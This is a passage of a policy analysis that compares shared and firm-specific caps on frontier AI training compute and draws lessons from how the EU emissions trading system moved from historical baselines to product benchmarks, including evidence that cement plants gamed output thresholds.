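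The same consideration affects the leader under the largest-run rule. If A pads its run from 10 units to 12, the first-year limit rises from 20 to 24 for every firm. A rival that would use the extra 4 units offsets some of A's gain. But if B can afford only 8 units that year, the higher limit doesn't help it, and A has as much incentive to pad as it would under a firm-specific cap. The leader therefore has the most incentive to pad when it is furthest ahead, and less if B grows quickly enough to reach the limit in the second or third year.

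A follower's weight is zero only for small changes. If B's run takes 9.5 units and the record is 10, adding half a unit to B's run does not change the limit, but every unit after that has a weight of one. Two developers close to the record can therefore each have a reason to exceed it.

The largest-run rule penalizes a developer for pausing less than a firm-specific baseline that is updated from the developer's own compute use. Every developer has the same limit under the largest-run rule, so A's limit is never lower than its competitors', even if A skips a year. If a rival sets a new record that year, the limit rises for everyone, including A. If no rival does, the limit stays the same and all developers lose a year's growth in permitted compute.

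### When the average holds back the leader

The average of A, B and C is 5 units, and doubling it gives a first-year limit of 10. A can repeat its last run but not exceed it, while B can use two and a half times as much compute as in its last run and C ten times as much. Including D's zero would lower the average to 3.75 and the limit to 7.5, so A would have to shrink its runs by a quarter. Averaging only A and B would raise the limit to 14. The choice of which companies to include in the average can matter more than the growth factor, and it gives companies a reason to split or merge.

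The leader can grow only if the growth factor exceeds the ratio of its run to the average, which is 2 here. To let A double in the first year, a regulator would need a factor of 4, but keeping that factor would quadruple everyone's limit in later years. The regulator could instead use 4 once to set the starting point and 2 from then on, which gives the fixed path in the table.

If the average is recalculated each year, the leader's permitted growth depends partly on the followers' runs. Suppose A repeats its 10 units in year 1 while B and C double to 8 and 2. The average is then 6.7 and the limit for year 2 is 13.3. If B had trained with 5 units instead of 8, the limit would have been 11.3. A follower that has no use for the full limit could therefore hold A back by keeping its own runs small, or by reporting them as small. This would lower the baseline, so an auditor looking only for inflated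 figures would miss it.

The leading companies may be much closer together than A, B and C. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the median estimates of five companies' total computing capacity at the end of 2025 range from 615,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) to 1.74 million for OpenAI, with an average of about 1.23 million. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.) If each company's largest run were in proportion to its total capacity, a cap of twice the average would let OpenAI's largest run grow by about 40 per cent and SpaceXAI's grow to four times its size. The runs are probably not in proportion, but the figures suggest that a cap based on the average of the top five would restrict the leader far less than in the invented example.

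### Followers converge on the limit

A shared limit restrains only the developers that have reached it. Everyone below it can go on growing as fast as money and chips allow. Suppose the limit starts from the leader's run and rises by a factor g each year, while a follower's runs grow by a larger factor h. If the leader's run is k times the follower's at the start, the follower reaches the limit after

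t = ln k / ln(h/g) years

If g = 2 and the followers grow fivefold a year, B catches up with the leader in one year and C in about two and a half. By year 3 all three can train with 80 units, whereas firm-specific caps would have held B to 32 and C to 8. The followers catch up sooner under a stricter limit. At Nardo's 58 per cent, C would need two years.

By this arithmetic, a company that started with the same fraction of OpenAI's compute as SpaceXAI would catch up in just over a year. The gap among those five is already small, so a shared cap would do more to help companies further behind.

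Some of the danger from advanced AI grows with the number of developers that have it. Each developer must protect its models from theft and criminal use, and the least careful one may matter more than the average. felipecalerof warns against staying just below dangerous capabilities without using the time well, because the delay gives models more time to leak or spread beyond the frontier companies. A growth cap creates this kind of delay. He also suggests that limits on each company's research compute may need to be combined with limits on the whole field, since progress at one company reaches others through published research and other spillovers.

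Convergence also gives a leader less time to hold back for safety work before a rival passes it. Under firm-specific caps, B could not pass a paused A until the second year. Under the fixed path, B may train with 20 units in the first year and pass A immediately, if it has the chips.

The effect reverses if the main worry is one company pulling so far ahead that neither competitors nor governments can check it. Several developers at the same limit can test each other's claims, and none can gain a decisive lead in scale by ignoring the others' concerns. Because they face similar restrictions, they may also find the rule easier to support. If the limit stays below the size at which models become dangerous, having more companies at the limit adds little risk. But nobody knows that size with much confidence, and better methods keep reducing it.

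Equal run sizes would not make developers equally capable. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology attributes that run to brute force, with money used in place of better algorithms. Under a largest-run rule, a run like this raises the limit for companies that use compute more efficiently. Each of them could then apply its better methods with twice as much compute as that run used.

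### Forecasts of models near the largest run

Researchers have forecast how many models will come within a set distance of the largest training run, though with reporting duties in mind rather than caps. A relative threshold has the advantage of moving with the industry. The EU's AI Act may already imply one. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the Act's provision on models with systemic risk arguably refers to whatever models are at or above the frontier at a given time, because lawmakers would have named a date if they had meant the frontier of that date. On that reading, the EU would have to update its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP as the frontier moves.

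*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes how a "frontier-connected" threshold could work. At the start of each three-month period, the regulator identifies the largest existing model. Any model trained during that period that is at least a tenth as large falls under the extra requirements. A cap could use the same method, so that developers always know the limit before they begin a run.

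Kumar and Manning forecast how many new models will come close to the largest training run in compute. They project the growth of training compute, the share that goes to the largest model and how developers divide the rest among smaller ones. They vary these inputs to produce 90 per cent prediction intervals and check the method against past years. Their median forecast for 2025 to 2028 is 14 to 16 new models a year within one order of magnitude of the largest run. They also forecast the number within half an order of magnitude (down to about a third of the largest run) and within one and a half (down to about a thirtieth).

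Epoch AI reached a somewhat lower figure by another method. Its researchers compared the sizes of training runs from 2010 to 2024 with the largest run of each year, then projected that distribution forward under three scenarios. In the median scenario, 11 notable models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest. The conservative scenario has 3 and the aggressive one 56. Part of the difference from Kumar and Manning may come from what Epoch counts. It includes only notable models with a training run of their own, so DeepSeek-V3 and the R1 model built on it count as one. Epoch acknowledges that the historical trend is weak, and its conservative figure of 3 is the historical median. By contrast, its median projection for a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP rises from 10 models by 2026 to over 200 by 2030.

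A regulator might thus have to examine one or two dozen models a year near the frontier, which is manageable, though the number would be much higher in the aggressive scenario. Both forecasts are for an industry without a cap. If a cap slowed the largest runs from fivefold growth to a doubling while smaller developers continued as before, more models would be near the frontier, so the forecasts are more likely to be too low than too high for an industry under a shared limit. The forecasts are also counts of models, and one developer may release several in a year.

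### Whether a regulator can observe the frontier

Caps based on the industry's largest or average run both require training compute figures, but the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes that the exact compute behind most frontier models is often proprietary. Outsiders depend heavily on Epoch AI, which estimates compute from a model's size and training data where it can, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. If a developer has published neither set of figures, Epoch infers the compute from benchmark scores.

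That last method's error is as large as a year's permitted growth. When Epoch tested it on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true amount. In Epoch's *Data on AI Models*, "confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within 10 and "speculative" within 30. Epoch's mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP labeled the figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative and gave none for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch couldn't tell whether another 22 models belonged on the list.

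The public record may also be out of date. Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was the largest known run in September 2025 and was still the largest in Epoch's summary a year later. Had the fivefold trend continued, someone would have trained a model with about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. A regulator that set the limit at double the public record would allow 10²⁷, less than half of what that developer had already used. Perhaps no one has trained anything larger than Grok 4. Transformer describes a period in which companies had too little compute to expand everything at once and prioritized other uses over pretraining. But the public record would look the same if someone had completed a larger run without disclosing it.

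Data centres are easier to observe than training runs. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its dashboard lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 as the largest known site in November 2026, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If the whole site trained one model for 100 days at 40 per cent of its peak speed, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or ten times the estimate for Grok 4. The actual run may be far smaller, and the site's owner may not be the one training there, since SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

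Total capacity is an equally poor guide to the size of a developer's largest run. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its capacity over time, and Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Google DeepMind's capacity at the end of 2025 runs from 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Even an exact total would not show how much went into one model. SpaceXAI had the lowest estimated capacity of the five but has the largest known run.

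A regulator would therefore have to require developers to report. The counting method already exists, at least in the EU. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, uses the hardware formula from the EU's guidelines for general-purpose AI:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × average utilisation

The Frontier Model Forum's hardware method leaves out utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. Utilisation is also the hardest term for an outsider to check. The Thomson report relies on estimates for its largest model, informed by utilisation measured in other training runs.

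The three shared rules require different amounts of this information. With a fixed path, the regulator needs no reports after the start to calculate the limit, but it still needs them to enforce it. The largest-run rule requires one reliable figure and some assurance that nobody has concealed a larger run. An average requires a figure from every member, and an overstatement by any of them raises the limit for all. Announcing the limit also discloses some of what the developers reported. If the growth factor is known to be 2, competitors can work out from a largest-run limit of 20 units that the leader's record is 10. A limit based on the average for five developers reveals only their combined total.

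## How the EU emissions trading system replaced historical baselines with benchmarks

The EU emissions trading system (ETS) has tried both baselines based on a plant's own past and baselines based on a standard for its whole industry. Since 2005, operators of power stations and large factories have had to hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. A cap fixes the total number of allowances. Operators buy some at auction or from each other, and industry gets many for free. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) puts the value of free allocation since 2013 at around €255 billion, almost as much as the €270 billion or more the system raised in revenue.

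Free allocation doesn't limit what a plant may emit. A plant that runs short buys more allowances, and a plant with spare ones sells them. The baseline therefore decides who pays, while the cap decides how much everyone emits together. The EU has changed the basis for free allocation to industry with each trading period, or phase:

| Phase | Years | Main basis for free allocation to industry |
|---|---|---|
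| 1 and 2 | 2005–2012 | National plans, largely based on past emissions |
| 3 | 2013–2020 | EU-wide benchmark times past production, with cuts for plants at low output |
| 4, first half | 2021–2025 | Updated benchmark times past production, adjusted when production changes by more than 15 per cent |
| 4, second half | 2026–2030 | The same with newer benchmarks, and a gradual end to free allocation in some sectors |

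### National plans based on past emissions

In the first two phases, each member state wrote a national allocation plan, which listed its installations (the ETS term for the sites it covers) and the free allowances each would receive. Most plans started from past emissions, a method known as grandfathering. Branger, Ponssard and colleagues note in *EU ETS, free allocations and activity level thresholds* (2014) that older schemes such as the US acid rain programme used free allowances to compensate the owners of existing plants for a change in the rules.

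Nobody had collected verified emissions data for all these sites before 2005, so governments' first plans relied heavily on figures from the companies, which stood to gain from reporting high emissions. In spring 2006 the first verified figures showed that 2005 emissions had been lower than the number of allowances issued, and the allowance price fell sharply. Companies could not carry phase 1 allowances into phase 2, and by the end of 2007 the allowances were almost worthless.

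That surplus doesn't measure how much the companies had exaggerated, because governments may have expected too much growth and some plants may have cut their emissions in response to the allowance price. A fixed allocation can also become too generous through no one's fault. If a plant receives allowances for its old level of production and then loses half its customers, it has allowances left over to sell. Branger and colleagues call such gains a persistent shortcoming of setting free allocation in advance.

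Updating the baselines could also give companies less reason to cut emissions early. Governments wrote their phase 2 plans while phase 1 was still running, so a company could reasonably expect its recent emissions to count towards its next allocation. It would have to surrender one allowance for an extra tonne emitted in the measuring year, but it might receive an extra free allowance in each of the five years of phase 2. It is hard to say how many companies delayed cuts for this reason, because a plant that puts off an improvement looks much like one that never planned it.

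### One plant under both rules

A hypothetical plant makes one million tonnes of a product a year and emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of product. The benchmark for this product is 0.8 allowances per tonne. All other factors in the formula are 1, and grandfathering covers past emissions in full.

| | Grandfathering | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Free allowances a year | 900,000 | 800,000 |
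| Balance at current emissions | 0 | 100,000 to buy |
| Balance if the plant cuts emissions to 0.7 tonnes per tonne | 200,000 to sell | 100,000 to sell |
| Free allowances after an update that measures the cleaner plant | 700,000 | 800,000 |
| Extra free allowances a year if the plant had emitted 50,000 tonnes more in the base year, with the same output | 50,000 | 0 |
| Extra free allowances a year if it had made 100,000 tonnes more product in the base year | 90,000 | 80,000 |

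As long as the allocation stays fixed, both rules reward the cut in emissions equally. The plant is 200,000 allowances a year better off in either case. The difference appears when the regulator updates the figures. Grandfathering then takes the 200,000 allowances back, while the benchmark leaves the plant with 800,000 because its output hasn't changed. (This assumes that the benchmark itself stays at 0.8.)

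Benchmarking thus removed the reward for past emissions, because two plants with equal output receive equal allocations even if one used to emit more. But it kept most of the reward for past production (see the last row). An operator who expects an update can no longer gain by running a plant inefficiently in the base year, but may still gain by running it more.

In phase 3, a plant's historical activity level was its median annual production in 2005–2008 or in 2009–2010, whichever was higher. The Commission adopted the rules in April 2011, too late for any plant to change its production in those years. A median also gives little weight to one exceptional year. The option to use the earlier period helped plants whose output had collapsed in the recession, but it meant giving them allowances for goods they might never make again.

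### How the best tenth sets the benchmark

The European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* lists 54 benchmarks. Of these, 52 are for products, such as grey cement clinker or newsprint, and the Commission estimated that they would cover about 75 per cent of the emissions eligible for free allocation. The other two are "fallback" benchmarks for processes without a product benchmark. They set allowances per terajoule of heat or fuel, so a plant's allocation depends on the energy it uses instead of its output. The heat benchmark covers about 20 per cent of eligible emissions and the fuel benchmark about 5 per cent. A separate method covers the small remainder, which comes from chemical processes rather than energy use.

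The starting value of a product benchmark was in principle the average emissions per tonne of product of the most efficient 10 per cent of installations in 2007 and 2008. In a hypothetical industry of 20 plants, if the two most efficient emit 0.76 and 0.84 tonnes per tonne of product, the benchmark is 0.80, and even the second-cleanest plant would have to buy some allowances. The same benchmark applies regardless of technology, fuel, plant size or location, a principle the Commission calls "one product = one benchmark".

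European industry associations collected the original data under the Commission's guidance, and outside verifiers checked it. Companies therefore helped produce the figures that would determine their own allocations. But only plants in or near the best tenth could affect the average used as the benchmark, so other plants could not raise it by overstating their emissions.

The Commission has since lowered the benchmarks twice. For 2021–2025, the yearly reduction was between 0.2 and 1.6 per cent of the starting value, which adds up to between 3 and 24 per cent over the 15 years from 2008 to 2023. Of the 54 benchmarks, 31 fell by the maximum 24 per cent. For 2026–2030, the EU raised the yearly reduction to between 0.3 and 2.5 per cent.

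The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1412* (2026) sets out the calculation for the current period. It starts with the average of the best tenth in 2021 and 2022 and compares this with the starting value. The difference gives a yearly reduction rate over 14 years, and the Commission then extends that rate over 20 years, to 2027/2028:

r = (starting value − recent average) / (14 × starting value)

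new benchmark = starting value × (1 − 20r)

The limits on the yearly rate keep the total reduction between 6 and 50 per cent. For grey cement clinker, the starting value was 0.766 allowances per tonne, and the best plants averaged 0.689 in 2021 and 2022. That is a fall of about 10 per cent in 14 years. Extending the same rate to 20 years gives a reduction of 14.4 per cent and a new benchmark of 0.656. Unless the best plants have improved since 2022, even they will be short of allowances on average.

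The limits have a large effect on some products. The heat benchmark started at 62.3 allowances per terajoule, but the best tenth of installations now average only 7.2. Extending that trend over 20 years would give a negative benchmark, so the 50 per cent limit on reductions applies and the value is 31.2. For hot metal, the liquid iron from blast furnaces, the best tenth averaged 1.360 tonnes of emissions per tonne of metal, worse than the starting value of about 1.328. The benchmark still fell by the minimum 6 per cent, to 1.248.

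Updating also weakens the incentive for the cleanest plants to improve. In the invented industry of 20 plants, if one of the best two cuts its emissions by 0.1 tonnes per tonne of product during the measuring years, the recent average falls by 0.05. Extending the trend from 14 to 20 years turns that into a cut of about 0.07 in the next benchmark, so the plant loses about 70 per cent of its yearly saving throughout the next period. With 200 plants in the industry, it would lose only about 7 per cent. If a benchmark is already at one of the limits, a small improvement does not change it. Based on this arithmetic from the formula, the problem seems confined to products with few makers.

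### From the benchmark to the allocation

Carbon Market Watch's *Survival guide to industry lobbying* (2021), from an environmental group that opposes free allocation, presents the formula under the heading "Four factors to rule them all":

free allowances a year = benchmark × historical activity level × carbon leakage factor × cross-sectoral correction factor

The main justification for free allocation has become preventing carbon leakage, the movement of production and its emissions to countries with weaker climate rules. Sectors on the EU's leakage list have a factor of 100 per cent (López Hernández, 2026, *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system*). The factor for other industrial sectors was 30 per cent until 2026 and falls to zero by 2030. If the invented plant were in one of those sectors, the 30 per cent factor would cut its allocation from 800,000 to 240,000.

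The law reserves 57 per cent of allowances for auction, and the correction factor keeps free allocation within the remainder. If the allocations that member states calculate add up to more than that, the factor reduces them all by the same proportion. It was 94.27 per cent in 2013 and fell to 78.01 per cent by 2020, after a court ruling led to a recalculation in 2017. At the 2020 rate, the invented plant would have received about 624,000 allowances. Over phase 3, the factor reduced free allocation to industry by an average of about 14 per cent.

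In 2021–2025 the correction factor was 100 per cent, so it had no effect. The EU can now also use a buffer of 3 per cent of all allowances to avoid a cut. If a cut is still needed, the most efficient 10 per cent of installations under each benchmark are exempt. The correction factor lets one company's claim affect everyone else's. For example, if a large sector gets a more generous benchmark and the total goes over the limit, plants in every other sector lose allowances.

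Since 2026, a further factor has reduced free allocation in some sectors. The carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) charges importers of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers and hydrogen a carbon price equivalent to the one EU producers face. The EU is phasing out free allocation to its own producers of these goods as it phases in the charge. The CBAM factor is 97.5 per cent in 2026, 51.5 per cent in 2030 and zero from 2034. With everything else unchanged, the invented plant would receive 780,000 allowances in 2026 and 412,000 in 2030. These sectors received about 54 per cent of all free allocation in 2021–2025, according to SteelOrbis' *Iron and steel among main drivers of lower industrial emissions in 2025*.

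Under a 2023 reform, an installation's free allocation also falls by 20 per cent if it hasn't carried out the recommendations of a required energy audit. The same cut applies to installations above the 80th percentile for emissions per tonne of a given product, unless they have an approved plan for reaching climate neutrality.

### Cement plants at the threshold

In phase 3 the EU tried to stop plants that produced very little from collecting allowances for their former output. It did so with steps:

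| Output as a share of the historical activity level | Share of the free allocation paid the following year |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent or more | 100 per cent |
| 25 to just under 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 10 to just under 25 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Under 10 per cent | None |

A plant just below a step can suddenly gain allowances by raising its output to reach it. If demand for the invented plant's product falls to 400,000 tonnes, 40 per cent of its historical level, it will receive 400,000 free allowances the next year. If it makes another 100,000 tonnes, it reaches the 50 per cent threshold and receives 800,000 instead. The extra output adds 90,000 tonnes of emissions, which leaves a net gain of 310,000 allowances. The plant would benefit from selling the extra product at a loss, as long as the loss was smaller than the value of those allowances.

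Branger and colleagues examined whether cement makers did this. They chose cement because making it emits a lot of carbon dioxide relative to its value, and because demand had dropped by half or more in several countries since 2007. Most of the emissions come from making clinker, the intermediate product that plants grind into cement. 2012 was the first year whose output determined allocations under the new rule.

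The researchers identified 246 clinker plants. Plants don't publish their output, so the researchers inferred it from verified emissions, which follow clinker production closely. They then estimated what each plant would have produced in 2012 without the thresholds, using the past relationship between clinker output and cement consumption in the plant's region and adjusting for the plant's own characteristics. A simple comparison with 2011 would have been misleading, because EU cement consumption fell by 13 per cent between the two years.

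In countries where consumption had fallen below 70 per cent of its 2007 level, plants bunched at the 25 and 50 per cent thresholds in 2012, but their estimated output without the rule did not. In the 2014 version of the study, the thresholds should have reduced the allocations of 42 of the 117 plants in these countries, but only 20 lost allowances. Almost all the excess production occurred in these countries, and it raised clinker output by an estimated 21 per cent in Spain and 42 per cent in Greece.

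In the published version, *EU ETS, free allocations, and activity level thresholds* (2015), Branger, Ponssard and colleagues estimated the excess at 6.4 million tonnes of clinker, or 5 per cent of EU output. The 2014 version had estimated 5.8 million tonnes of clinker and 5.2 million tonnes of additional carbon dioxide.

Companies could reach a threshold in three ways. The first was to move production between their own plants. One Portuguese company raised one plant's emissions from 34 to 64 per cent of their historical level, while emissions at its other two plants fell but stayed above the threshold. The second was to export. Net clinker exports from the low-demand countries rose from 1.56 million tonnes in 2011 to 5.88 million in 2012, much of it to Africa and Latin America. The third was to use more clinker in cement in place of cheaper additives, which raised emissions per tonne of cement.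 Cement executives interviewed for an earlier study had confirmed that they adjusted production in response to the thresholds.

The thresholds therefore saved far fewer allowances than intended. According to the 2014 version of the study, if no company had changed its behaviour, cement plants would have received 144.5 million free allowances without thresholds and 127.4 million with them. They actually received 138.1 million, so strategic production undid nearly two-thirds of the intended saving. In the published study, the actual reduction was 4 per cent, compared with the 32 per cent that a linear rule would have achieved. A linear rule (output-based allocation) counts every tonne equally, so plants have no threshold to reach, but it also acts as a subsidy to production.

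The estimates of excess output depend on the model of what plants would otherwise have produced. Based on the interviews, the researchers also assume that the allocation rule did not affect the price or consumption of cement in the EU. The bunching is stronger evidence, because weak demand alone is unlikely to have put so many plants exactly at the thresholds. The bunching appeared even though an allowance cost only about €8 in 2012. At a higher price, companies would have had more to gain by adjusting their output to the thresholds.

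### Allocation that follows production

In phase 4 the EU replaced these steps with more frequent adjustments. Operators report their production each year, and the authorities adjust the free allocation if average production over the last two years is more than 15 per cent above or below the historical activity level.

For the invented plant, the limits are 850,000 and 1,150,000 tonnes. If it makes 900,000 tonnes in one year and 840,000 in the next, the average is 870,000 and it keeps all 800,000 allowances. If it instead makes 780,000 in the second year, the average is 840,000, which is 16 per cent below the historical level. An adjustment in proportion to output would then reduce its allocation to 672,000 allowances.

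The new rule makes allocation follow production much more closely. Under the old thresholds, the same plant could have lost almost half its output without losing any allowances. Allocation still jumps at the new thresholds, though by less. The plant could have raised its average from 840,000 tonnes to the 850,000-tonne limit by making 20,000 tonnes more in the second year. It would have emitted another 18,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and kept 128,000 allowances. A growing plant has a similar reason to push its average just past 1,150,000 tonnes.

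A plant loses far fewer free allowances at the 15 per cent threshold than it did at the old 50 per cent one, but more plants are likely to come near it, since output often changes by 15 per cent without a crisis. Averaging over two years makes it harder to cross the threshold with a short burst of production, though the burst then counts in two successive averages. The Commission says it has adopted rules against manipulating the adjustments.

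A new plant has no historical activity level, so the phase 3 formula used its capacity instead. The phase 4 formula uses the plant's output in its first full calendar year of normal operation. The allowances come from the new entrants' reserve, which the EU holds back for plants that open after it has calculated the main allocation. The reserve lets the EU give these plants free allowances without raising the cap. It also supplies the extra allowances for existing plants that grow by more than 15 per cent.

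Branger and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found that reserving free allowances for new plants subsidizes investment. In one of them, Meunier and others concluded that the reserve could lead to too many new cement plants. Allocation by capacity strengthens this effect, because a company gets more allowances for a larger plant even if it doesn't expect to use all the capacity. Plants that close lose their free allocation, and Fowlie and others found that this rule can keep old, inefficient plants open longer than output-based allocation would.

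### Product definitions and the dispute of 2026

Once the formula no longer included past emissions, a firm's allocation depended more on how its product was defined. Makers of white cement clinker receive 0.890 allowances per tonne in 2026–2030, while makers of grey clinker receive 0.656. A single benchmark for both would have substantially reduced the white clinker makers' allocation. The Commission says it chose products based on their emissions, the number of installations and how uniform the products were. All three criteria leave room to argue over where one product ends and another begins.

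Incentives also depend on which stage of production the benchmark covers. With a benchmark per tonne of cement, a company could keep its allocation while buying clinker from elsewhere, which would shift the emissions to the supplier. The EU's benchmark is per tonne of clinker, so a company that replaces some of the clinker in its cement loses free allowances as its emissions fall. This weakens the incentive to cut the clinker share, which is one of the most efficient ways to make cement cleaner.

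The EU has since widened several definitions so that cleaner products can compete on equal terms. The clinker benchmarks now cover alternative binders, and hydrogen made from water with electricity falls under the hydrogen or ammonia benchmark. The hot metal benchmark now covers steel made by direct reduction, which doesn't use a blast furnace. But the law excludes direct reduction plants from the average that sets the benchmark for 2026–2030, so they can receive the same allowances per tonne as blast furnaces without lowering the benchmark.

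The European Commission (2024) removed a rule that had reduced the allocations of plants that use electricity in place of fuel, so that electrified plants would receive the same free allocation as their competitors. For 14 product benchmarks, it still counted the emissions from generating that electricity when it averaged the best tenth of plants, which raises the averages and makes the benchmarks more generous. The Brussels Times' *EU emissions trading benchmark overhaul may shield industry from cost surge* puts the financial effect at around €4 billion over 2026–2030.

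The largest dispute concerned the heat and fuel benchmarks, which were due to fall by 34 per cent. López Hernández describes months of pressure before the Commission adopted the new values. Energy-intensive companies asked it to keep these benchmarks at their 2021–2025 level or reduce them by no more than the legal minimum. Italy, Czechia, Greece, Poland and Romania wanted to freeze the old values until a wider reform. Spain's industry minister suggested separate values for different temperature ranges, since industrial processes vary so much in the heat they need. Carbon Market Watch (2026) supported the update and praised the Commission for sticking to the rules under what it called "continuous attacks".

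On 15 June 2026, 17 member states voted for the new benchmark values, 5 voted against and 5 abstained. *EU countries back controversial ETS benchmark update after concessions* (Makuch, 2026) reports that the Commission secured the vote by promising to review its method and to give industry more free allowances. The Commission adopted the values on 26 June, almost halfway through the first year to which they apply. On average across all benchmarks, they reduce free allocation in 2026 by more than 16 per cent compared with 2021.

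The Commission kept its promise three weeks later, on 17 July, when it proposed additional free allowances worth €6 billion under the heat and fuel benchmarks. On 12 November the Council and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on a larger amount, which both still had to approve formally. The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* divides the total of roughly 121 million allowances into 88 million that were available under existing rules, 28 million that installations had forfeited by failing to meet conditions such as the energy audits, and 5 million for highly exposed sectors. EUbusiness' *EU institutions agree new rules for free carbon allowances* (2026) values the increase at more than €10 billion.

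In July the Commission also proposed extending free allocation in the CBAM sectors by four years, to 2038. Other sectors at risk of leakage could receive up to the full benchmark amount until 2038. Starting in 2031, installations would have to invest the value of their free allowances in cutting emissions within the EU. The EU hopes to agree on these proposals in early 2027.

These changes do not bring back allocation by past emissions, but companies and governments now try to influence the benchmark itself, and succeeding can be worth more than any change in a single plant's production. The November agreement would also replace the single fuel benchmark with separate ones for each sector, so the number of allowances per terajoule of fuel would differ between sectors. This would particularly help ceramics makers.

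## Compute allowances tied to output and a benchmark

The EU's benchmarks stopped rewarding plants for their past emissions but still rewarded them for production. If a regulator gave AI developers compute allowances in proportion to something they produce, it would likewise reward them for producing more of it. Economists had described how this reward works a decade before the EU adopted its benchmarks.

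### Free allowances as a subsidy to production

Suppose a firm makes q units of a product, emits e tonnes of carbon dioxide per unit and receives A free allowances, each worth p. With price and production cost measured per unit, its profit is

profit = (price − production cost) × q − p × (e × q − A)

If A is fixed, making one more unit costs the firm the production cost plus p × e. If the firm instead receives b allowances for each unit it makes, A equals b × q, and one more unit costs the production cost plus p × (e − b). The extra unit is cheaper by b × p, the value of the allowances that come with it.

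The hypothetical plant from the EU examples emits 0.9 tonnes per tonne of product and has a benchmark of 0.8 allowances per tonne. Suppose production costs €60 a tonne and an allowance costs €80. With a fixed allocation, one more tonne of product costs the plant €132. If the allocation grows with output, the extra tonne brings allowances worth €64, so its cost falls to €68. The plant will then sell that tonne to a customer who pays €70, although it costs €132 with its emissions included. Cutting emissions to 0.8 tonnes per tonne of product saves the plant €8 per tonne under either rule, so its incentive to produce more cleanly is the same.

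Fischer (2001), in *Rebating Environmental Policy Revenues*, derived this subsidy for several kinds of scheme, including permits allocated by output. Under a fixed cap, the subsidy makes compliance more expensive. As firms produce more, allowances become scarcer and their price rises until firms cut emissions per unit further than they otherwise would. Fischer and Fox (2005), in *Output-Based Allocation of Emissions Permits for Mitigating Tax and Trade Interactions*, describe the same shift. Product prices rise less, so customers have less reason to conserve, and more of the emissions reduction comes from lowering energy use per unit.

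Under standard assumptions, how a government allocates permits affects who gains financially but not who emits. Fowlie (2012), in *Updating the Allocation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Permits*, explains that this no longer holds when future permits depend on current production. In her model of an industry without foreign competition, the loss to society grows with the square of the share of compliance costs that the government rebates, so rebating half the costs causes a quarter of the loss that rebating all of them would.

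Governments accept this loss mainly to prevent carbon leakage. Fischer and Fox simulated a US carbon market in *On the Scope for Output-Based Rebating in Climate Policy* and found that output-based allowances for energy-intensive industries with foreign competitors could increase welfare more than auctioning the allowances and using the revenue to lower taxes. Extending the subsidy to electricity tended to reduce welfare in the same comparison. The case for the subsidy is stronger when customers switch more readily to suppliers outside the scheme and when those suppliers emit more. The equivalent of leakage for compute would be users moving to developers in countries without a cap and helping pay for larger training runs there.

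The simple formula also assumes that each firm is too small to affect the industry average, which is a poor assumption for frontier AI. If a regulator divides a fixed pool of allowances in proportion to output, a developer with a share s of total output gains allowances worth only b × p × (1 − s) from producing one more unit. A developer with 40 per cent of output therefore gets 60 per cent of the full subsidy. Because the pool is fixed, all of that gain comes from its rivals, who have the same reason to expand and take it back.

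### Allocating by past emissions in a closed market

A regulator could try to avoid the output subsidy by basing allowances on emissions, or on compute, but that rewards what it wants to limit. In *Economic Implications of Alternative Allocation Schemes for Emission Allowances*, Böhringer and Lange (2003) compared allocation by output with allocation by emissions in trading systems whose firms take the allowance price as given. They found that allocation by output was a distinctly cheaper way to preserve production and jobs in energy-intensive industries. Allocation by emissions also subsidizes output, but it lowers the effective price of emitting as well.

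The ranking changes if the market is closed, meaning that the total number of allowances is fixed and the price is determined within the market. Lange and Böhringer (2003), in *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances*, concluded that the allocation in such a market must not depend on past output. The best rule in their two-period model gives each firm allowances in proportion to its first-period emissions, plus an amount its own decisions cannot change.

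Suppose, for example, that emissions stay within the cap when emitting a tonne costs €80. If each tonne emitted in the first period earns a firm half an allowance in the second, worth €40, firms will bid the first-period price up to €120. Ignoring discounting, every firm still pays a net €80 per tonne, so the reward changes nobody's behaviour. A reward for output doesn't cancel out in this way, because it favours firms that produce a lot for each tonne they emit and encourages all firms to produce more.

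A national market in training compute would probably be closed, since there is no international market where developers could buy permits. The result therefore favours grandfathering, but only after trading has begun. A rising allowance price is what cancels the reward for padding, and no such price exists in a measuring year before the scheme starts, or at any time under firm-specific caps without trading.

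### Four ways to measure a developer's output

Frontier developers have no established measure of output. Candidates include tokens served, revenue, capability per FLOP and published safety work. A scheme based on any of these would need a way to measure it, safeguards against developers inflating it and a rule for developers that have no customers. The analysis below relies on the allocation formula and invented figures, because no such scheme has produced any evidence.

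In the invented industry, the largest runs of A, B, C and D took 10, 4, 1 and 0 units of compute. Suppose A sells an expensive model to a few companies, B sells a cheap one to millions of people, and the regulator has allowances for 30 units of training to share out:

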